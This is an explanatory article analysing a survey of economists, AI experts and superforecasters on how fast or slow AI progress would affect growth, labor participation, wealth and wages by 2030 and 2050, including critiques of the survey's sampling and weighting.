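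Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by the time new technologies take to spread, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. *Groupthink*, a blog post written with AI assistance, objects that these are different kinds of obstacle, because an aging population offsets the gains from AI, whereas a chip shortage limits how much AI anyone can use.

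Economists expect annual growth of 3.5% in 2045–50 if AI progress is rapid and 2.0% if it is slow, so they expect rapid progress to add about 1.5 points a year compared with slow progress. The slow scenario is a better baseline than the overall forecast because it has the same aging population as the rapid scenario, while the overall forecast already includes some benefit from AI. Measured against the overall forecast, the gain from rapid progress is only one point.

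### Fewer people in the labor force, but little unemployment

Labor force participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025. To estimate how much of the fall to 55.0% is due to AI, Karger and colleagues compared the rapid scenario with the slow one, starting from a more recent reading of 62%:

- Fall by 2050 with rapid progress: 62.0 − 55.0 = 7.0 points
- Fall by 2050 with slow progress: 62.0 − 59.2 = 2.8 points
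- Difference: 4.2 points

About 270 million people are aged 16 and over, so 4.2 points is roughly 11 million people, which the researchers round to 10 million lost jobs. They caution that worlds with rapid and slow AI progress might also differ in other ways. "Lost jobs" is a loose description, since some people might leave work early because they or their families had become richer.

Most of this change would not appear in the unemployment rate, which counts only people who are looking for work. If progress is rapid, economists expect unemployment of 6% in 2050, and AI experts expect 8%.

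The economists also ranked occupations by how they expected employment to change by 2030. They were most optimistic about health professionals and personal care workers, and most pessimistic about clerks, machine operators and assemblers. Their forecasts showed no relationship with Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings. The ratings cover only language models, whereas the forecasts also account for robots, trade and an aging population. Even so, a high exposure rating does not mean that economists expect an occupation to shrink.

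If AI progresses rapidly, economists expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth in 2050, up from 71.2% in 2023. They expect workers' share of business output to fall from 55.5% to 45%, but median household income to rise from $80,610 to $100,000 after inflation. *Groupthink* criticizes the economists for giving no mechanism for the higher income beyond a larger economy.

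A larger economy is enough, however. At growth rates of 3.3% to 3.5%, output would be about 2.3 times as large after 25 years. Even with a smaller share, workers' total income would rise by more than 80%:

2.3 × 45 / 55.5 ≈ 1.86

A 24% rise for the median household is well below that, even allowing for population growth. AI experts expect faster growth than economists but a lower median income, $95,000. They also expect workers' share to fall further, to 40%, but that alone doesn't explain the lower median, because workers' total income would still rise more under their forecasts than under the economists'.

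The economists thought a federal job guarantee would raise participation more than any of the five other policies in the survey, but only 13.7% supported it, compared with 57.1% of the public. The policy they supported most, at 71.8%, was retraining for people who lose jobs in industries at high risk of automation.

### What the medians hide

The economists were much less sure about what would happen under rapid AI progress. Karger and colleagues report that the economists' 80% range for growth in 2045–50 runs from 1.0% to 7.0%, and for labor force participation in 2050 from 45.5% to 61%. Participation of 61% would be almost unchanged from today, while 45.5% would mean that more than half of adults were neither working nor looking for work.

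Some individual answers were more extreme. One superforecaster, who put the chance of human extinction at 40% if artificial general intelligence arrives, gave −100% as the low end of the range for growth. Medians keep such answers from dominating the results, but they can also represent a view that few respondents hold.

To see whether this had happened, Karger and colleagues separated respondents who expected growth of at least 5% in the rapid scenario from those who expected less. The table shows their median forecasts of participation in 2050 if progress is rapid:

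| | Expect growth of 5% or more | Expect growth below 5% | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 46.6% (15 people) | 58.0% (44 people) | 55.0% |
| Superforecasters | 30.0% (10 people) | 59.0% (22 people) | 54.6% |

Most of the superforecasters behind the 54.6% median expect a small decline, but a minority expect most people to stop working, so the median doesn't reflect a moderate consensus. The pattern also suggests that people who expect AI to make the economy grow very fast tend to think it will do so by replacing workers.

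### Do experts disagree about AI or about its effects?

Someone who expects little growth may doubt either that AI will become very capable or that capable AI will change the economy much. Better benchmark results could settle only the first doubt.

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. They range from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to 30 points in Epoch AI's GATE model. Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham's conclusion that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

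The extremes of the list support this view. Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years. A 2024 model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI can do all tasks within 20 years, produces growth of 18% a year and an 85% fall in wages. Economists with such different assumptions about AI could agree completely about economics. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) similarly traces a spread of 0.1% to 30% to three assumptions, and argues that they can already be tested against evidence.

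However, a model's output can differ from its author's forecast. Cunningham notes that GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, doesn't expect 30% growth in the US over the next ten years.

Karger and colleagues tested the question on individual people. They used variance, the average squared distance from the mean, to measure how widely possible outcomes are spread. In outline, their method has four steps:

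1. Fit a curve to each economist's low, middle and high growth forecasts, both overall and for rapid progress.
2. Use that economist's probability of rapid progress to work out what the two curves imply for slow or moderate progress.
3. Pool everyone's curves and calculate the total variance.
4. Divide the variance according to where it comes from.

For growth in 2025–30, the economists' forecasts give this result:

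| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely rapid progress is | 0.3% |

Only the second and fourth rows are disagreement between people, and the second is about 50 times as large. Variance uses squared distances, which exaggerates the contrast. The total standard deviation is 1.49 percentage points, so in ordinary units:

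- Disagreement about effects: √0.161 × 1.49 ≈ 0.60 points
- Disagreement about AI: √0.003 × 1.49 ≈ 0.08 points

On this measure, disagreement about the effects of AI is still seven or eight times as large as disagreement about AI progress. For participation in 2050, disagreement about effects accounts for 39.7% of the variance among economists and 61.7% among AI experts, while disagreement about AI progress accounts for less than 1% in both groups.

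The method understates disagreement about AI in one respect. The researchers asked for low and high forecasts only for the overall outcome and for the rapid scenario, so they had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios. Economists disagreed most about the chance of slow progress, and the second row of the table includes some of that disagreement.

The raw forecasts give an idea of how much this matters. Between the economists at the 25th and 75th percentiles, the probability of slow progress differs by 43 points. Median growth is 2.0% with slow progress and 2.6% with moderate progress, so this difference changes expected growth by about a quarter of a point:

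0.43 × (2.6 − 2.0) ≈ 0.26

The economists at those percentiles differ by 0.7 points within the slow scenario, 0.8 within the moderate one and 1.6 within the rapid one. Disagreement about effects is therefore still larger, but by a factor of roughly three to six.

Another problem is that each scenario combines office work, research, creativity and robotics. Two people who both imagine rapid progress may picture AI with different abilities, and the method would count this as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it is small. Respondents whose written explanations departed from the scenario descriptions usually did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

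The researchers' reply is less convincing for 2050. The scenarios say nothing about AI after 2030, so two economists who agree about 2030 might disagree completely about AI progress over the following 20 years. One economist expected AI to reach the level of the rapid scenario by 2050 under every scenario. So some of the disagreement about 2050 that the researchers attribute to economics must be about AI.

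Both sides can be right, but about different groups. As Cunningham argues, people who build the most extreme growth models disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do. Typical economists have fairly similar expectations of AI in 2030 and disagree more about how quickly firms will use it, whether new jobs will replace old ones, and how governments will respond. Karger and colleagues admit that their sample may not include the people with the boldest views of AI.

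### How much a change of mind about AI moves the growth forecast

Suppose an economist starts with the average probabilities from the survey and the median growth forecast for each scenario. The expected growth rate for 2025–30 is then:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.47%

This is almost the same as the 2.5% that economists gave as their overall forecast. Now suppose that impressive benchmark results persuade the economist to move 30 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress:

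| | Growth 2025–30 | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.0% | 38.6% | 8.6% |
| Moderate | 2.6% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Rapid | 3.3% | 14.0% | 44.0% |
| **Expected growth** | | **2.47%** | **2.86%** |

The probability of rapid progress has more than tripled, but expected growth has risen by only 0.4 percentage points. After five years, the economy would be about 2% larger than in the original forecast. Even an economist who became certain of rapid progress would expect growth of 3.3%.

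The dates in the questions partly explain this. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the growth forecast covers the five years up to the beginning of 2030. Even in the rapid scenario, most of that growth would happen before AI reached the level described. The same 30-point shift adds 0.45 points to economists' forecast for 2045–50, or 0.8 points with AI experts' growth forecasts.

Mixing medians in this way is only approximate. An average of medians is not generally the median of the combined forecast, and a small chance of extremely fast growth would raise the expected rate without changing any median. It also ignores links between people's answers. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens, while another gives it no chance and would expect 3%. Both expect 2% otherwise. Their own forecasts are 3.6% and 2.0%, which average 2.8%.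 Averaging their probabilities and growth rates first gives only 2.5%:

0.2 × 4.5 + 0.8 × 2.0 = 2.5

Evidence that changes economists' views of AI progress might also change their views of its economic effects. For example, if a company released a much better model and showed that customers were cutting costs with it, economists would have reason to revise both.

As a rough check, LEAP's panel answered a shorter version of the same questions in February 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey, and slow progress a 25% chance, compared with about 40%. The median forecast of growth for 2025–30 was 2.5% in both surveys, although LEAP's economists expected half a percentage point more growth in 2045–50. The two surveys polled different people, so the differences aren't direct evidence that anyone changed their mind. But they show that a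 group can expect considerably faster AI progress without expecting noticeably faster growth this decade.

### The scenarios and AI in late 2026

The scenarios' descriptions of freelance software work are the easiest parts to compare with test results. GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon is about a working week, which suggests that it succeeds at about 80% of eight-hour tasks if the usual gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons holds. That is well above the slow scenario, in which AI can do "roughly half" of eight-hour jobs, but short of the moderate scenario, in which it can do "almost all" jobs of up to five days.

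Clients' standards could change this conclusion. In METR's earlier comparison, maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed automated tests. If clients did the same with Astra's work, they would accept about 40% of its eight-hour jobs, slightly below the slow scenario's level. That estimate is probably too low, because newer models may write code that maintainers like better.

The rule about reliability complicates this further, because an AI can reach a 50% success rate in two ways. If it always succeeds at half of the jobs and always fails at the rest, it can handle half of them. If it has an even chance of succeeding at every job, it handles none of them as reliably as a professional. METR's results for GPT-5 were a mixture of the two.

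The Remote Labor Index is little help in judging freelance software, because its top automation rate of 41.3% comes mostly from design, video and other work outside software. On balance, AI in late 2026 seems to be between the slow and moderate scenarios for freelance software, with four years still to go.

AI is further ahead in mathematics than in bookkeeping. By late 2026 it had solved a Millennium Prize problem, whereas in the slow scenario it rarely finds new, workable solutions to difficult problems. In the rapid scenario, no human bookkeeper can outperform AI, but in the accounting tests that Benchek and colleagues ran in July, no model passed more than 2.6% of tasks on all eight attempts.

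Benchmarks can't measure much of the rest. No benchmark tests whether an AI can manage a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive, negotiate a book contract and run the marketing campaign, or keep a multiday operation on track when suppliers fail. Whether a novel deserves a prize is a matter of taste. Tests of office work also provide no evidence about whether robots can clean up in a stranger's kitchen or driverless taxis can go anywhere a person can drive.

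The panel in 2030 will therefore have to weigh measured progress in software and mathematics against impressions of progress in everything else. If cognitive AI advances quickly while household robots remain clumsy, panel members could reasonably disagree about which scenario came true. That unevenness might matter more for the economy than which scenario they choose, since software that replaces bookkeepers affects different people from a robot that replaces assemblers.

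### Early answers from a small sample

The survey closed before most of 2026's advances. In its short quiz on the current state of AI, the correct answer for the longest software tasks that AI could usually complete was "a few hours". When the survey began, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of projects. Respondents who saw today's results would probably give the slow scenario a lower probability, but the updating example suggests that their growth forecasts for this decade would change much less.

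*Groupthink* argues that all three scenarios were too optimistic, since even the slow one has AI writing literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student. This criticism now looks wrong about cognitive work, though it may still prove right about robots. The post also objects that members of the public had to imagine an expert panel's verdict for much less pay than the economists. The public received $30 to $40 for the whole survey, while economists could claim at least $500. This is a good reason to give the public's answers less weight than the economists'.

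The way the researchers presented the questions may have made answers more cautious. The survey displayed past data prominently beside each question, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to it. The researchers also told respondents what LEAP's experts had predicted about the three scenarios, which could have pulled respondents' own probabilities toward those figures.

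Participation was very low. The researchers invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, of whom 147, or 3%, finished the survey. They then removed 26 people who didn't meet their criteria. The economists who remained were younger and more European than those invited:

| | Economists in the sample | Economists invited |
|---|---|---|
| Based in North America | 35% | 55% |
| Based in Europe | 60% | 41% |
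| More than 20 years' experience | 26% | 57% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 10% | 26% |

Only two of the 69 came from the list of well-known economists, which includes Nobel laureates.

To correct for this, Karger and colleagues gave more weight to experienced and North American economists. They report that this makes little difference overall, and it left the overall growth forecasts unchanged at 2.5%. But it had a substantial effect on the forecasts for 2050:

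| Economists' median | Before reweighting | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Growth 2045–50, if rapid | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Participation 2050, overall | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| Participation 2050, if rapid | 58.0% | 55.0% |

The researchers reply that these changes are well within the range of uncertainty. They are, but without the weights, participation would fall from 62% by four points instead of seven. The most heavily weighted economist counts 13 times as much as the least heavily weighted, so the 55% figure depends a good deal on a few people. As with LEAP, weights also can't correct for a greater interest in AI among those who chose to take part.

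The researchers also checked each person's answers for consistency. For example, a person's overall growth forecast should lie between their lowest and highest forecasts for the three scenarios. The researchers asked economists, AI experts and superforecasters to review answers that looked wrong, and dropped those that remained contradictory. These corrections lowered the economists' growth forecast for 2025–30 under rapid progress from 3.5% to 3.3% and left their overall growth forecasts at 2.5%.
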